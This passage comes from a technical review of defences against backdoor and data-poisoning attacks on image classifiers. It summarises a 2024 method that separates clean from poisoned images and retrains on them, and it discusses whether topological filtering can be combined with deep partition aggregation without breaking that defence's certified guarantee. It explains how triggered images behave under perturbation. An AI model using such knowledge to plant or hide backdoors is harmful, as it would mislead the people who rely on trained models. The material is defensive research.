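Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, go further by reusing the poisoned images. They first pick out a few clean examples, relying on the finding that small changes to an image affect a backdoored model's prediction less when the image carries a trigger. They make the model unlearn those examples and retrain it on the rest, so that it recognises the backdoor but misclassifies clean images. They use this model to separate the clean images from the poisoned ones in the whole dataset. They then train a new model on the clean images, relabel the poisoned ones, and fine-tune the new model on everything.

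Pu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of almost 0% across eight attacks and four datasets, with little loss of accuracy. Three were adaptive attacks designed to evade earlier defences. This is the best evidence here for combining the approaches, although it comes from the method's developers.

TopoFilter could in principle supply cleaner data to deep partition aggregation. But filtering the whole dataset before splitting it into groups would invalidate the proof that each insertion changes at most one vote, because one poisoned example can change the neighbour graph and so affect which examples the filter keeps in several groups. Filtering each group separately preserves the guarantee, as long as the filter and the training are deterministic. With 250 groups on CIFAR-10, however, each graph would have only about 20 images per class, probably too few to form reliable components.
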